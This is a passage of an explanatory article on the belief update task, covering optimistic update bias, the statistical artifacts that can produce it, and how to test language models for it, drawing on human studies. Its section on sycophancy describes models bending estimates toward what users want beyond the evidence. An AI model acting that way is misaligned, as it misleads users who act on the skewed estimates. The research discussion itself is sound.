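# Testing whether language models revise estimates more readily after favorable evidence

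## What the test measures

The belief update task is a psychological test in which someone estimates a probability, reads a relevant statistic, and estimates again. In one trial, a participant puts their chance of being burgled at 40%. The experimenter then tells them the rate is 30% for people of similar age, location and income. Asked again later, the participant answers 33%.

Psychologists run many such trials to test whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that they do, and many studies have found the same. Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the pattern is a statistical artifact, which the usual analysis can produce even in someone with no bias. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because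 people bring them news and ask what to expect.

In the burglary trial, the first estimate is 40% and the second is 33%. The information is the 30% base rate, which is how often an event happens in a stated population. The estimation error is the distance between the first estimate and the information, here 10 points. It is how far the estimate would have to move to match the information. The update is the change from the first estimate to the second, and it is positive when the estimate moves toward the information. Here it is 7 points. If the participant had gone to 45% instead, the update would have been −5 points.

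Valence is whether an outcome or a piece of news is good, bad or neutral for a named party. Direction is whether the news pushes the estimate up or down. Burglary is a bad outcome and turned out to be rarer than the participant thought, so the news was good and its direction was down.

Now suppose the same participant puts the chance of card fraud at 20%, reads that the base rate is 30%, and raises the estimate to 24%. This is bad news, and the estimation error is again 10 points, but the update is only 4. The update bias is the average update after good news minus the average update after bad news, which is 3 points over these two trials. Researchers call a positive bias optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

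*A guideline and cautionary Note* (Sharot and Garrett, 2022) recommends at least 40 events, and preferably up to 80, partly because the experimenter cannot fix in advance how many trials will bring good news. That depends on the participant's first estimates, and a trial is dropped if the first estimate equals the base rate. The paper also describes a second measure, the learning bias. For each participant, the experimenter fits one line to the good-news trials and another to the bad-news trials, each predicting the update from the estimation error, and then subtracts one slope from the other. A slope of 0.7 means that the line predicts 7 more points of update for every 10 more points of error.

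### Good news and downward news

An event can be good or bad, and the information can move its probability up or down, which gives four kinds of trial.

| Event | Information moves the number up | Information moves the number down |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (a burglary) | Bad news: likelier than expected | Good news: less likely than expected |
| Good (winning a grant) | Good news: likelier than expected | Bad news: less likely than expected |

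Most studies with the task have used only the top row. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, for instance, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) asked their 123 participants only about adverse events. For these events, good news always calls for a lower estimate, so a participant who lowers numbers more readily than they raise them, for any reason, will look like an optimist.

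Researchers disagree about whether people have such a habit. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported lopsided updating about neutral events, where no news is good or bad. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) found none in new data on events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks.

The bottom row lets an experimenter separate the two explanations. Let *v* be the extra update due to news being good, and *d* the extra update due to information pointing to a lower number. The measured update bias is *v* + *d* for bad events and *v* − *d* for good events, because good news about a good event points to a higher number. If bad events give an update bias of 5 points and good events give −1, then *v* is 2 and *d* is 3, and most of what looked like optimism in the top row was a preference for lower numbers.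 This calculation works only if the two effects add and the estimation errors are about the same size in every cell, which takes some care to arrange. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) and *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* both collected data for all four cells, and their results do not entirely match.

### How far an estimate ought to move

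The update bias compares responses to two kinds of news. It leaves open how large either response should have been. The usual standard for that is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim with probability *p* are *p*/(1−*p*), so a probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

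The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a participant first estimates 40%, then learns that the house has a feature half as common among homes that burglars enter as among homes they leave alone. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.33 and the probability falls to 25%. That 25% is the Bayesian benchmark, the second estimate that Bayes' rule gives for the first estimate and the evidence.

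Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 40% are −0.41 (using natural logarithms), the evidence contributes −0.69, and the sum is −1.10, which is 25% again. On this scale, the same evidence always moves an estimate by the same amount, whereas the change in percentage points depends on the starting estimate. A likelihood ratio of 1/2 takes 80% to 67%, 40% to 25% and 10% to 5%. Equally strong evidence for and against a claim can also move an estimate by different numbers of percentage points. From 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the participant's estimate by 17 points to 57%, while a ratio of 1/2 lowers it by 15. A perfect reasoner would therefore show a small update bias in percentage points on that pair of trials. The bias would be pessimistic, because burglary is a bad event and the estimate of its probability rises more than it falls.

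A base rate is harder to use as evidence because it describes other people, so how far a participant should revise depends on how they think they compare with those people. Garrett and Sharot (2023) accounted for this with a procedure their critics had used. They also asked each participant to estimate the average person's risk, then divided the odds of the personal estimate by the odds of that average. The result serves as a likelihood ratio for whatever the participant knows about their own case. Someone who says 40% for both has a ratio of 1 and should go to the stated 30%. Someone who says 40% for themselves but 50% for the average person believes they are safer than most, has a ratio of 0.67, and should go to 22%. The second estimate of 33% falls short by 3 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, and an observer who has only the three numbers from the basic trial can't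 determine which is right.

### Biases that are easy to confuse with this one

A participant who estimates their burglary risk at 10%, reads that the base rate is 30% and moves to 30% started out far too hopeful but made no mistake in updating. Psychologists call this error in the first estimate unrealistic optimism. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied something close to it in 16 language models. They asked each model for the probability that a venture or plan would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail, then checked whether the two answers were consistent. In their main comparison, the models learned nothing new between the questions, so the scores cannot show how the models respond to new information.

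Conservatism is updating too little in both directions. A participant who moves 3 points for every 10 the evidence warrants, after good and bad news alike, learns poorly but has an update bias of zero, so a researcher who looked only at the update bias would miss the conservatism. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports that conservatism is widespread in people, and that pessimistic revision was more common than optimistic revision among its participants.

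Confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that agrees with an earlier answer, is harder to separate from optimistic updating. If a model has said that a startup will probably survive, a strong sales report supports that answer and is also good news for the founder, so both biases predict that the model will give the report extra weight. If the model has instead said that the startup will probably fail, confirmation bias would give more weight to bad news, while optimistic updating would give more weight to good news. A test therefore needs trials that begin from pessimistic answers as well as optimistic ones. This is a practical concern for language models, since *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model was more confident in its earlier answer when that answer stayed visible, although it also gave opposing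 advice too much weight.

### When the subject is a language model

Before researchers can sort a language model's trials into good and bad news, they have to decide whom the news is good for. A person estimating their own risk of burglary has a stake in the answer, but a language model has no home that could be burgled. Psychologists have faced a milder form of this problem when studying how people estimate risks to others. In *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism*, Kappes, Faber and colleagues (2018) had participants imagine a bad event happening to a friend or a stranger, and estimate that person's risk before and after seeing the average.

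When a language model is tested, the evidence could be favorable to the model itself, the user, or a third person. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compared models' estimates for an abstract subject with their estimates for themselves. That comparison involved no new information, and it isn't obvious what should count as good fortune for a language model. The user is a more natural choice, and allows a comparison that would be hard to arrange with people. A forecast of falling house prices is good news for a user who is buying and bad news for one who is selling, so an evaluator can keep the evidence and its direction the same and change only the valence.

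A model's stated probability also differs from a person's because a language model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The same prompt may therefore yield 40% on one run and 30% on the next. This variation alone can look like an update. For example, a model might answer 30% or 40% with equal chance each time and ignore the statistic it reads, which is 35%. The runs that began at 40% will average 35% the second time, and so will the runs that began at 30%, so both groups appear to have moved 5 points toward the statistic.

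Because a model's answers can vary randomly, researchers ask each question more than once or remove the randomness. Cho and Koshiyama ran each question five to ten times. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried several methods in *BASIL*, a framework for comparing models' answers with Bayes' rule. They took one answer with the randomness set to zero, took repeated answers with it turned up, and asked the model how many times out of ten it would call a claim true. A single answer with no randomness is repeatable, but it doesn't show how widely the other possible answers are spread.

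A model given the base rate can simply copy it. Some of Cho and Koshiyama's control questions stated the rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, and every model repeated the number. A model that did the same in the belief update task would correct its entire estimation error on every trial. Its update bias would then be zero, which would show only that it can copy a number. A fair test probably has to use evidence that the model must weigh. The evaluator must also decide whether to keep the first estimate in the conversation, since a model that cannot see its earlier answer has little reason to stick to it.

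The common explanation of the human result is that people want to feel good about their own future and discount evidence that spoils the feeling. A similar asymmetry in a model's answers would not show that the model wants anything, because the model could have picked up the pattern from text that hopeful people wrote or from training that rewarded encouraging replies. Atwell and colleagues call stated probabilities "behavioral commitments" and do not assume that they correspond to internal states. The same approach seems right here and loses little, because a user who acts on a skewed estimate suffers the same harm whatever produced it.

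### Sycophancy, and what is at stake for users

Sycophancy is a model's shift toward what its user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence in the user's words justifies. The evidence condition is essential because users often know things the model doesn't, and the model should change its answer when it learns them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) likewise identifies the fault as the excess weight that models give to a user's unsupported assertion.

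Sycophancy and an optimistic update bias often shift a model's estimates in the same direction, since most users hope for good outcomes, but they can also have opposite effects. For example, a founder might write that their company is finished, then mention a large new order. A model that defers to the founder's stated belief will raise its estimate of survival too little. A model with an optimistic update bias will raise it too much, but so will one that caters to the founder's hopes. The cleanest evidence would come from news about people in whom the user has expressed no interest, because the model would have no apparent hopes or beliefs to cater to.

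The distinction matters most when evidence arrives bit by bit. For example, a project might have an even chance of finishing on time and then be the subject of ten independent reports, five favorable with a likelihood ratio of 2 and five unfavorable with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The reports cancel out, so the Bayesian benchmark ends at 50%. A model that gave each unfavorable report half its proper weight in log-odds would end at 85%. No single revision would look outrageous to a project manager following the estimates, or to an investor asking about a shareholding after each quarter's results. Users may also be poor at noticing the bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

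If a model revises medical estimates more readily after good news, it could lead a patient to put off seeing a doctor. The opposite bias is also possible, and could lead to needless alarm and treatment. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports larger revisions after evidence that a patient was getting worse than after matched evidence of improvement.

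## Calculations and simulations: how an unbiased subject can look biased

The belief update task can produce an update bias of several points, in either direction, even when a subject's answers depend only on the numbers and not on whether the event is a burglary or a grant. Defenders of the task agree with Shah and colleagues that this can happen, and have published their own simulations of it. The two sides disagree about which experiments it affects. A false bias can come from the room the scale leaves for an update, the rule that sorts trials into good and bad news, the conversion of odds into percentages, or random variation in the answers.

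### Unequal room

An estimate for an event with a base rate of 20% can be up to 80 points too high, but at most 20 points too low. *A guideline and cautionary Note* gives an example with leukemia. A participant who starts at 50% and reads that the rate is 20% might go down to 28%, while one who starts at 10% might go up to 18%. A lower risk of leukemia is good news, so the update is 22 points after good news and 8 points after bad news, an update bias of 14 points. Yet the bad news closed slightly more of the gap between the first estimate and the base rate, 80% compared with 73% for the good news.

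For a simple subject, the size of the false bias is easy to work out. Suppose the first estimates fall evenly between 0 and 100, and the subject always moves a fraction *k* of the way to the base rate *b*. The estimates above *b* are too high by (100 − *b*)/2 points on average, and the estimates below it are too low by *b*/2. For a bad event, this gives

false update bias = *k* × (100 − *b*)/2 − *k* × *b*/2 = *k* × (50 − *b*)

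For a bad event, a subject who moves each estimate halfway to the base rate shows a false bias of 15 points when the base rate is 20%, 10 points when it is 30%, and none when it is 50%. For a good event the sign reverses, so 15 points becomes −15. In the earlier notation for the four kinds of trial, *d* is 15 and *v* is zero when the base rate is 20%.

Garrett and Sharot (2017) tested this by simulation, using four lists of base rates. Two came from experiments by Shah and colleagues and contained mostly rates well below 50%. The other two came from Garrett and Sharot's own study, and their rates clustered around 50%. The program ignored valence. For each event, it drew a first estimate at random from the whole response scale, then a second at random from the numbers between the first estimate and the base rate. For example, it might start at 10%, receive a base rate of 36% and move to 30%,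 an update of 20 points.

Garrett and Sharot ran 1,000 simulated experiments for each list. They found a statistically significant update bias in 100% of the runs with the skewed lists, optimistic for bad events and pessimistic for good ones. They found a significant bias in only 5% of the runs with the centered lists, which is the rate chance alone produces at the usual significance threshold.

The 100% figure shows how reliably the false bias appears, and a large enough experiment would detect even a small one. The simulation probably exaggerates the bias's size, because the program picks its first estimate without regard to the event and is as likely to put leukemia at 90% as at 10%. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, report the actual estimation errors from the experiments by Shah and colleagues. For bad events, the errors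 averaged 12.07 points when the news was good and 8.30 when it was bad. For good events, they averaged 7.33 when the news was good and 13.61 when it was bad. An unbiased subject who always corrected half of the error would therefore have shown an update bias of about 1.9 points for bad events and −3.1 for good ones.

Part of this imbalance came from how the experimenters produced the statistics. According to Marks and Baines, in three of the five experiments Shah and colleagues made up a base rate by adding or subtracting between 17% and 40% of the participant's first estimate. The base rate could therefore be at most 4 points from an estimate of 10%, but up to 32 points from an estimate of 80%. High estimates also tended to be followed by lower statistics, perhaps because raising an estimate of 90% by even 17% would take it above 100%. In their own experiment, Marks and Baines instead added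 or subtracted between 3 and 25 percentage points, whatever the first estimate was. They also kept the statistics between 10% and 90%, so some inequality remained near those limits. For example, a participant who had said 15% could receive a number at most 5 points lower.

Both sides treat a bias that changes sign between good and bad events as a sign of an artifact. According to Marks and Baines, Shah and colleagues reasoned that if the task design were producing the optimism, good events should produce pessimism, and found that they did. Garrett and Sharot reply that the reversal came from the skewed lists, and that earlier studies either had equal estimation errors or controlled for the difference. The reply is persuasive about room for error, because the original task used base rates between 10% and 70% and accepted answers between 3% and 77%, so the largest possible overestimate and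 underestimate were both 67 points. Unequal room therefore explains results from skewed lists better than it explains the original finding. Garrett and Sharot (2023) make the same objection to Burton and colleagues' experiments on neutral events, in which the base rates averaged close to 30% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

Centering the base rates doesn't always prevent a false appearance of bias, because the room to update also depends on the first estimates. Suppose three bad events have base rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, centered on the 3–77% scale, and a cautious subject answers 30% to all three. The 20% rate is good news, 10 points from the estimate, and the other two are bad news, 10 and 30 points away. If the subject moves halfway to the base rate each time, the average update is 5 points after good news and 10 after bad news, which looks like pessimism.

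Limits on the response scale had already caused problems in an older test of optimism, in which people rate their chance of an event against the average person's, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which everyone taking this test knows their own future. About 6% of people in the UK will get lung cancer, and these people answer +3. The other 94% know they won't get it and might answer −1, since the average risk is already low. The group average is then 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism even though everyone was right about their own future. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to give a number more than 15 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3. With a rare good event, the same arithmetic makes the group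 look pessimistic.

### Trials in the wrong group

Whether a base rate is a pleasant surprise depends on what the participant believed about other people's risk. But researchers usually decide whether it is good or bad news by comparing it with the participant's estimate of their own risk.

Suppose a participant believes that 40% of people like them will be burgled, but has reason to feel safer than most, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Their odds are 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33, so they put their own risk at 25%. They then learn that the base rate is 30%. This is lower than they thought, so by Bayes' rule their odds fall to 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.21 and their estimate to 17.6%. A researcher who compares the 30% with the 25% will record this as bad news, and will record an update of −7.4 points because the estimate moved away from 30%. The participant made no mistake, but appears to have lowered their estimate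 in response to bad news.

The effect on a whole experiment can be large. The table follows the same participant through four bad events, each with a true base rate of 30%. The participant's beliefs about the base rate are too low by 20 and 10 points for two of the events and too high by 10 and 20 points for the others. (The figures come from unrounded values.)

| Believed base rate | First estimate | Second estimate | Sorted by own risk | Sorted by believed base rate |
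|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 17.6% | Bad news, 12.4 | Bad news, 12.4 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | Bad news, 6.5 | Bad news, 6.5 |
| 40% | 25.0% | 17.6% | Bad news, −7.4 | Good news, 7.4 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.6% | Good news, 15.7 | Good news, 15.7 |

When the researcher sorts trials by the subject's estimate of their own risk, the average update is 15.7 points after good news and 3.9 after bad news, so a perfect Bayesian appears to have an optimistic update bias of about 12 points. Sorting by the believed base rate instead moves one trial to the other group and shrinks the bias to about 2 points. For a subject who feels less safe than average, with a likelihood ratio of 2 and the same four beliefs, sorting by own risk gives a pessimistic bias of about 22 points.

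Adding good events to the experiment may not expose this artifact. Suppose a researcher thinks that 20% of applicants win a certain grant, and puts their own chance at 33% because their likelihood ratio is 2. On learning that the rate is 30%, they should raise their estimate to 46%. But 30% is below their original estimate, so the usual analysis treats it as bad news and records an update of −12.8 points. People who consider themselves safer than average from burglary and likelier than average to win grants will therefore seem to resist bad news about both. Because the apparent bias has the same direction for good and bad events, it looks like a true effect of valence.

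Garrett and Sharot (2017) accept that trials can end up in the wrong group, as when someone estimates their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average risk at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. They argue that this affects few trials and has no practical consequence. Their evidence comes from *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), which asked 32 participants to estimate both their own risk and the average risk, and sorted the trials both ways. Sorting by own risk gave an average of 36.75 good-news trials and 39.03 bad-news trials per participant, while sorting by the believed base rate gave 45.38 and 30.59. On average, at least eight trials per participant changed groups, about one in nine. The true number may be higher because moves in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. In their 2023 experiment, a quarter of the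 trials on neutral events would have changed groups.

That number is not trivial, although the optimistic bias in the 2014 data survived the change. Sorting by the believed base rate also unbalanced the room for updates, which is the average distance between the base rate and the participant's own estimate. With the usual method, this distance was 20.37 points for good news and 18.90 for bad news, and the difference was not significant. After the change, the distances were 18.32 and 21.73, and the difference was significant. A researcher who fixes the sorting therefore has to check the room for updates again.

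### The curve of the probability scale

The 2 points of bias that remained in the table have a different cause. If *r* is the likelihood ratio and *b* is the base rate, now written as a fraction, Bayes' rule gives a personal risk of

*p* = *rb* / (1 − *b* + *rb*)

When *r* is 1, *p* equals *b*, so a 10-point correction to the base rate moves the estimate by 10 points. For any other ratio, the graph of *p* against *b* is a curve with slope *r*/(1 − *b* + *rb*)². When *r* is 0.5, the slope rises from 0.62 at a base rate of 20% to 0.78 at 40%, so the same correction moves the estimate more at the higher base rate.

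Suppose the true base rate of a bad event is 30%. A person with a ratio of 0.5 who had believed it was 40% should lower their own estimate by 7.4 points, from 25.0% to 17.6%. If they had believed it was 20%, they should raise their estimate by 6.5 points, from 11.1% to 17.6%. Both beliefs were wrong by 10 points, but the good news, that the base rate is lower than they thought, moves them further. When the ratio is 2, the graph bends the other way and the bad news moves them further. Someone who had believed 40% should lower their estimate by 11.0 points, from 57.1% to 46.2%, while someone who had believed 20% should raise it by 12.8 points, from 33.3% to 46.2%. An ideal reasoner can therefore seem optimistic or pessimistic, depending on how they think they compare with other people.

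In their reply, Garrett and Sharot (2017) describe a simulation that Shah and colleagues built on this effect. It used a single base rate of 30% and 52 simulated Bayesians. Of these, 93% had likelihood ratios below 1, and the average ratio was 0.70. The group showed an optimistic update bias although every member followed Bayes' rule. According to the reply, Shah and colleagues noted that ratios above 1 should produce the opposite pattern.

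Garrett and Sharot object that the simulated ratios do not match those of real people. In their 2014 data the average was 1.12, not significantly different from 1, and an independent group had found an average of 1.55. They conclude that Bayesians with realistic ratios would show no optimistic bias.

Two sets of trials with the same average ratio can give Bayesians update biases of opposite sign. Ten trials split evenly between ratios of 0.5 and 2 have an average ratio of 1.25, and so do nine trials at 0.5 and one at 8. With a true base rate of 30% and believed rates of 40% and 20%, the even split gives Bayesians an update bias of −0.5 points, while the uneven one gives them a bias of +0.3. A few large ratios can also pull the average above 1 even when someone feels safer than average about nearly everything. Garrett and Sharot recognize part of the problem, noting that a person can rate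 their own risks lower than other people's on average and still have an average ratio of 1 or more. In their 2014 study, 84% of participants rated their own risks lower on average.

It is better to apply Bayes' rule to each trial separately, as Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017) did in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*. They asked 27 people about 80 bad events and used each participant's estimates of their own risk and the average risk to calculate a Bayesian benchmark for every trial. The likelihood ratios averaged 1.56 on good-news trials and 1.54 on bad-news trials, although 56% of them were below 1. Bayes' rule required average updates of 11.04 points after good news and 11.97 after bad news. Ideal reasoners with these participants' beliefs would therefore have looked slightly pessimistic, but the participants leaned toward optimism.

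The Bayesians leaned toward pessimism even though most of the ratios were below 1, because the distortion in percentage points is larger for a ratio of 2 than for a ratio of 0.5. If half of a group had a ratio of 2 and the other half had a ratio of 0.5, the group would show a pessimistic bias of about 1.3 points on the four beliefs in the table after correct sorting.

In this dataset, the curve of the probability scale cannot explain the participants' optimism, because its effect is in the opposite direction. Shah and colleagues were still right that the effect exists, and its sign could differ with other people or another list of events. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also invented their base rates to control the number of trials and the size of the errors. Their Bayesian benchmark assumes that participants fully believed these numbers, but 60% of the participants said that some of them seemed odd.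 The invented rates averaged 34% on good-news trials and 59% on bad-news trials. If the true risks were mostly closer to 34%, a sensible participant might have trusted the bad news less because it was less plausible. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux argue that uncertainty should affect both kinds of trial equally, since they assigned events to good or bad news at random. Random assignment balances the events, but it doesn't make the two sets of numbers equally believable.

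### Random variation in the answers

If someone's answers vary at random, an unusually high first answer tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low first answer by a higher one. This is called regression to the mean, and it is why the model in the earlier example seemed to learn from a statistic it ignored. The false updates there were equal in both directions because the statistic lay midway between the model's two answers. When the statistic is closer to one answer than the other, the same variation also looks like bias.

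Suppose an evaluator asks a language model for the chance that a company will suffer a data breach, shows it a statistic of 35%, and asks again. The statistic has no effect on the model, which answers 20%, 30% or 40% with equal probability each time. Its second answer therefore averages 30%, whatever its first answer was.

| First answer | News | Average second answer | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
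| 20% | Bad | 30% | 10 |
| 30% | Bad | 30% | 0 |
| 40% | Good | 30% | 10 |

The average update is 10 points after good news and 5 after bad news, so a model that ignored all the evidence has an optimistic update bias of 5 points. If the statistic were 25%, the first answer of 30% would fall in the good-news group and the bias would be −5 points.

A simple rule covers both cases. Over many runs the second answers have the same average as the first ones, so the total of all the falls must equal the total of all the rises. If a fraction *q* of the first answers lie above the statistic, and the rest lie below it, then

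average downward update / average upward update = (1 − *q*) / *q*

In the example, *q* is 1/3, and the downward updates are twice as large as the upward ones. The rarer kind of news always appears to have the larger effect. For bad events, a model that usually underestimates the risk will look optimistic, and one that usually overestimates it will look pessimistic. For good events, the reverse is true.

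The evaluator can remove this error by collecting two separate sets of first answers, using one to sort the trials and the other as the starting point for the update. In the example, the second set averages 30% in both groups, so the false update disappears from both. Adding runs without this change would only give a more precise measurement of the false 5 points.

Harris and colleagues explain that even errors that favor neither direction pull average estimates near the ends of the scale toward the midpoint, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 100%. Suppose a subject's best estimate is 5% and a random slip moves each answer up or down by 10 points. The upward slips give 15%, but the downward slips stop at 0, so the average answer is 7.5%. If the subject then reads that the rate is 5%, the high answers have 10 points of room to revise and the low ones only 5, so random error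 can create unequal room even when the subject's underlying estimate is exactly right.

Comparing people or models with a Bayesian benchmark does not avoid the problem, since the benchmark depends on the first answer. The participant in the earlier example believes the base rate is 40%, has a true likelihood ratio of 0.5, and would normally put their own risk at 25%. If they happen to say 35% this time, the researcher will calculate a ratio of 0.81, and the benchmark after they are told a base rate of 30% will be 25.7%. The participant then gives a second estimate of 17.6%, which is correct given their true ratio. Their estimate has dropped by 17.4 points compared with 9.3 for the benchmark, so they seem to have overreacted to good news.

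### What a correction for estimation error can do

Larger errors leave room for larger updates, so researchers often include the estimation error in their statistical model or divide each update by it. Garrett and Sharot (2017) tested the first method on their skewed lists. For each list, they simulated another 20 experiments with 20 participants each, controlling for the difference in average estimation error between good and bad news. The false bias was no longer significant in 19 of the 20.

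This is good evidence that the correction handles unequal room for updating, at least for a subject like the simulated one. That program moved half the distance to the base rate on average, so its updates were proportional to its estimation error, which fits the correction's assumption of a linear relationship. People and language models may not update in proportion to their errors, so the correction may work less well for them.

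The correction does not fix trials sorted into the wrong group, and it can make their effect worse. In the table of four events, sorting by own risk left one good-news trial, with a first estimate of 33.3% and a base rate of 30%. Its estimation error was 3.3 points, but the correct update was 15.7 points. The three bad-news trials had an average error of 16.2 points and an average update of 3.9. If updates are expected to grow with the error, the participant looks even more optimistic after the correction.

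The correction also doesn't remove the effect of the curve. After the researcher sorts the four trials by the believed base rate, the participant's errors about that rate are 10 and 20 points for good news and the same for bad news. Because the errors don't differ between good and bad news, the correction changes nothing, and the false bias of 2 points remains. To remove it, the researcher has to calculate the Bayesian benchmark for each trial.

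Random variation can make the correction fail too. In the data-breach example, the first answers of 30% and 40% are both 5 points from the statistic, but the average update is 0 from the first and 10 from the second. Comparing only trials with equal errors therefore doubles the false bias, from 5 points to 10. Dividing each update by the error on that trial is worse still, because it gives an average score of 2.0 after good news, as if the model had moved twice the distance to the statistic, and 0.33 after bad news. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) used this method with human participants. The smaller the error, the more a chance difference between two answers can affect the score. A participant who misses the statistic by 1 point and whose next answer happens to differ by 5 points can score 5 or −5, when full correction scores 1.

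## Human experiments with life events

The belief update task dates from a 2011 experiment by Sharot, Korn and Dolan. Participants estimated their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, and revised their estimates more when an event turned out to be rarer than they had thought. The base rates came from sources such as Britain's Office for National Statistics. The experimenters also recorded brain activity, and Marks and Baines report that in participants who scored high on general optimism, activity in one part of the frontal lobe corresponded less closely to how far they had underestimated each risk. That fits the idea that optimists discount bad news, but it can't show whether doing so was a mistake.

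Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked only about bad events, but some of their questions asked for the chance that an event would not happen. On those trials, participants who got good news should have raised their estimates. Garrett and Sharot did the same in 2014 and reported no sign that the wording changed the update bias. This is evidence against a simple habit of lowering numbers, but it doesn't address unequal room on the scale, because reversing a question doesn't change the size of the correction. Someone who puts their risk of leukemia at 50%, when the base rate is 20%, has 30 points to correct. If asked about their chance of avoiding leukemia, they answer 50%, learn that the rate is 80%, and again have 30 points to correct.

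### Average risk, memory and the Bayesian benchmark

In their 2014 study of 32 people, Garrett and Sharot found an optimistic update bias whether they sorted the trials by the participant's own risk or by the believed base rate. The bias remained after they adjusted for the other differences they found between good-news and bad-news trials, such as participants' experience with the events.

Participants also rated how good or bad they found each statistic. The ratings correlated at 0.50 with the statistic's distance from the participant's own risk, and at 0.55 with its distance from the believed base rate. People seem to judge the news against both numbers, so sorting the statistics by either comparison alone doesn't fully capture what feels like good news.

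The same participants also revised their estimates of the average person's risk. The bias in these estimates disappeared once Garrett and Sharot sorted trials by the believed base rate and adjusted for other differences, chiefly the larger number of good-news trials. This result supports the usual explanation that people discount bad news to feel better about their own future, since they should have less reason to discount it when estimating the population's risk. The support is fairly weak, because Garrett and Sharot tested for bias in each type of estimate separately and did not test whether it was larger in one than in the other.

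Forgetting could also make updates small. At the end of the experiment, participants misremembered the statistics by about 14 points on average, which is a large error given that their first estimates were off by about 20. They remembered good and bad news about equally poorly, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the bias, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the evidence participants rejected and how much they forgot.

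Participants in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's study did not have to remember anything, because they made all their estimates about an event within one trial, with the earlier numbers still on the screen. They updated by an average of 7.53 points after good news and 6.45 after bad news, an update bias of 1.08 points (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.99).

These participants made 68% of the update that the Bayesian benchmark required after good news and 54% after bad news. Measured against the benchmark, the gap between good and bad news is about 2 points, twice the raw bias, because the benchmark required larger updates after bad news. Conservatism was a larger error than this gap, since participants fell 3.5 points short of the benchmark even after good news.

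Garrett and Sharot applied a Bayesian benchmark to their 2014 data and likewise found that participants deviated further from it after bad news than after good news. Shah and colleagues had used the same kind of benchmark in their experiments but did not consistently find this pattern. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux attributed the difference to noise, including memory errors and variable numbers of events and participants. That is plausible, but their own study had only 27 participants and used invented base rates.

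Averages may also hide large differences between people. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found that pessimistic revision was more common than optimistic revision, but people varied widely, and a sizable fraction updated largely as Bayes' rule requires. A small average bias could come from a slight bias in most people or a strong bias in a few.

### Experiments with good events

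Shah and colleagues argued for including good events, and found that the apparent optimism turned into pessimism. They analyzed five experiments with several techniques and found no evidence of optimistic updating in any. They acknowledged that all of the techniques have important weaknesses and that no robust test yet exists.

Besides the skewed base rates, Garrett and Sharot object that Shah and colleagues used real statistics for bad events but invented ones for good events. They add that some of the good events, such as eating at a favorite restaurant, are nearly certain to happen in a lifetime. A participant who answers 99% can hardly learn that the event is more likely than they thought. Garrett and Sharot also say that the reversal was no longer significant in one experiment after adjusting for estimation error, and that Shah and colleagues omitted the figures for two others in which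 they said the reversal remained significant.

Garrett and Sharot needed good events with real base rates to run a fairer version. They surveyed people aged 20 to 30 in the United States about 100 everyday events, and used 227 respondents' answers to calculate how often each event had happened in the past four weeks. The good events included discovering a new song they liked, and the bad ones included an argument with a relative. Garrett and Sharot then chose 54 events with base rates centered on 50%.

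Another 142 people of the same age estimated their chance of experiencing each event in the next four weeks, read the base rate, and estimated again. They then rated the events, and Garrett and Sharot used each person's ratings to classify the events as good or bad for that person. The researchers had excluded 56 of the 200 people they recruited because of possible depression, since earlier studies had found no optimistic bias in depressed people. Most experimenters in this field make similar exclusions, so their results describe people with few symptoms of depression, not the whole population.

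For bad events, the average update was 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad news. For good events, it was 8.71 after good news and 7.79 after bad news. With *v* as the extra update due to good news and *d* as the extra update due to information pointing to a lower number, this gives

*v* + *d* = 10.66 − 6.62 = 4.04

*v* − *d* = 8.71 − 7.79 = 0.92

Adding the equations gives *v* = 2.48, and subtracting them gives *d* = 1.56. On these figures, valence accounts for about three-fifths of the update bias for bad events, and direction accounts for the rest.

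This calculation uses raw means, so it does not adjust for differences in estimation error or memory. When Garrett and Sharot adjusted each participant's averages for these differences, good news still had a significant effect overall. The bias did not differ significantly between good and bad events.

Marks and Baines ran a similar experiment with 51 people, using 20 good and 20 bad events from the list Shah and colleagues used. They invented the base rates in a way that kept the estimation errors closer to equal. Their raw means show a very similar split.

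| Average update, in points | Garrett and Sharot (142 people) | Marks and Baines (51 people) |
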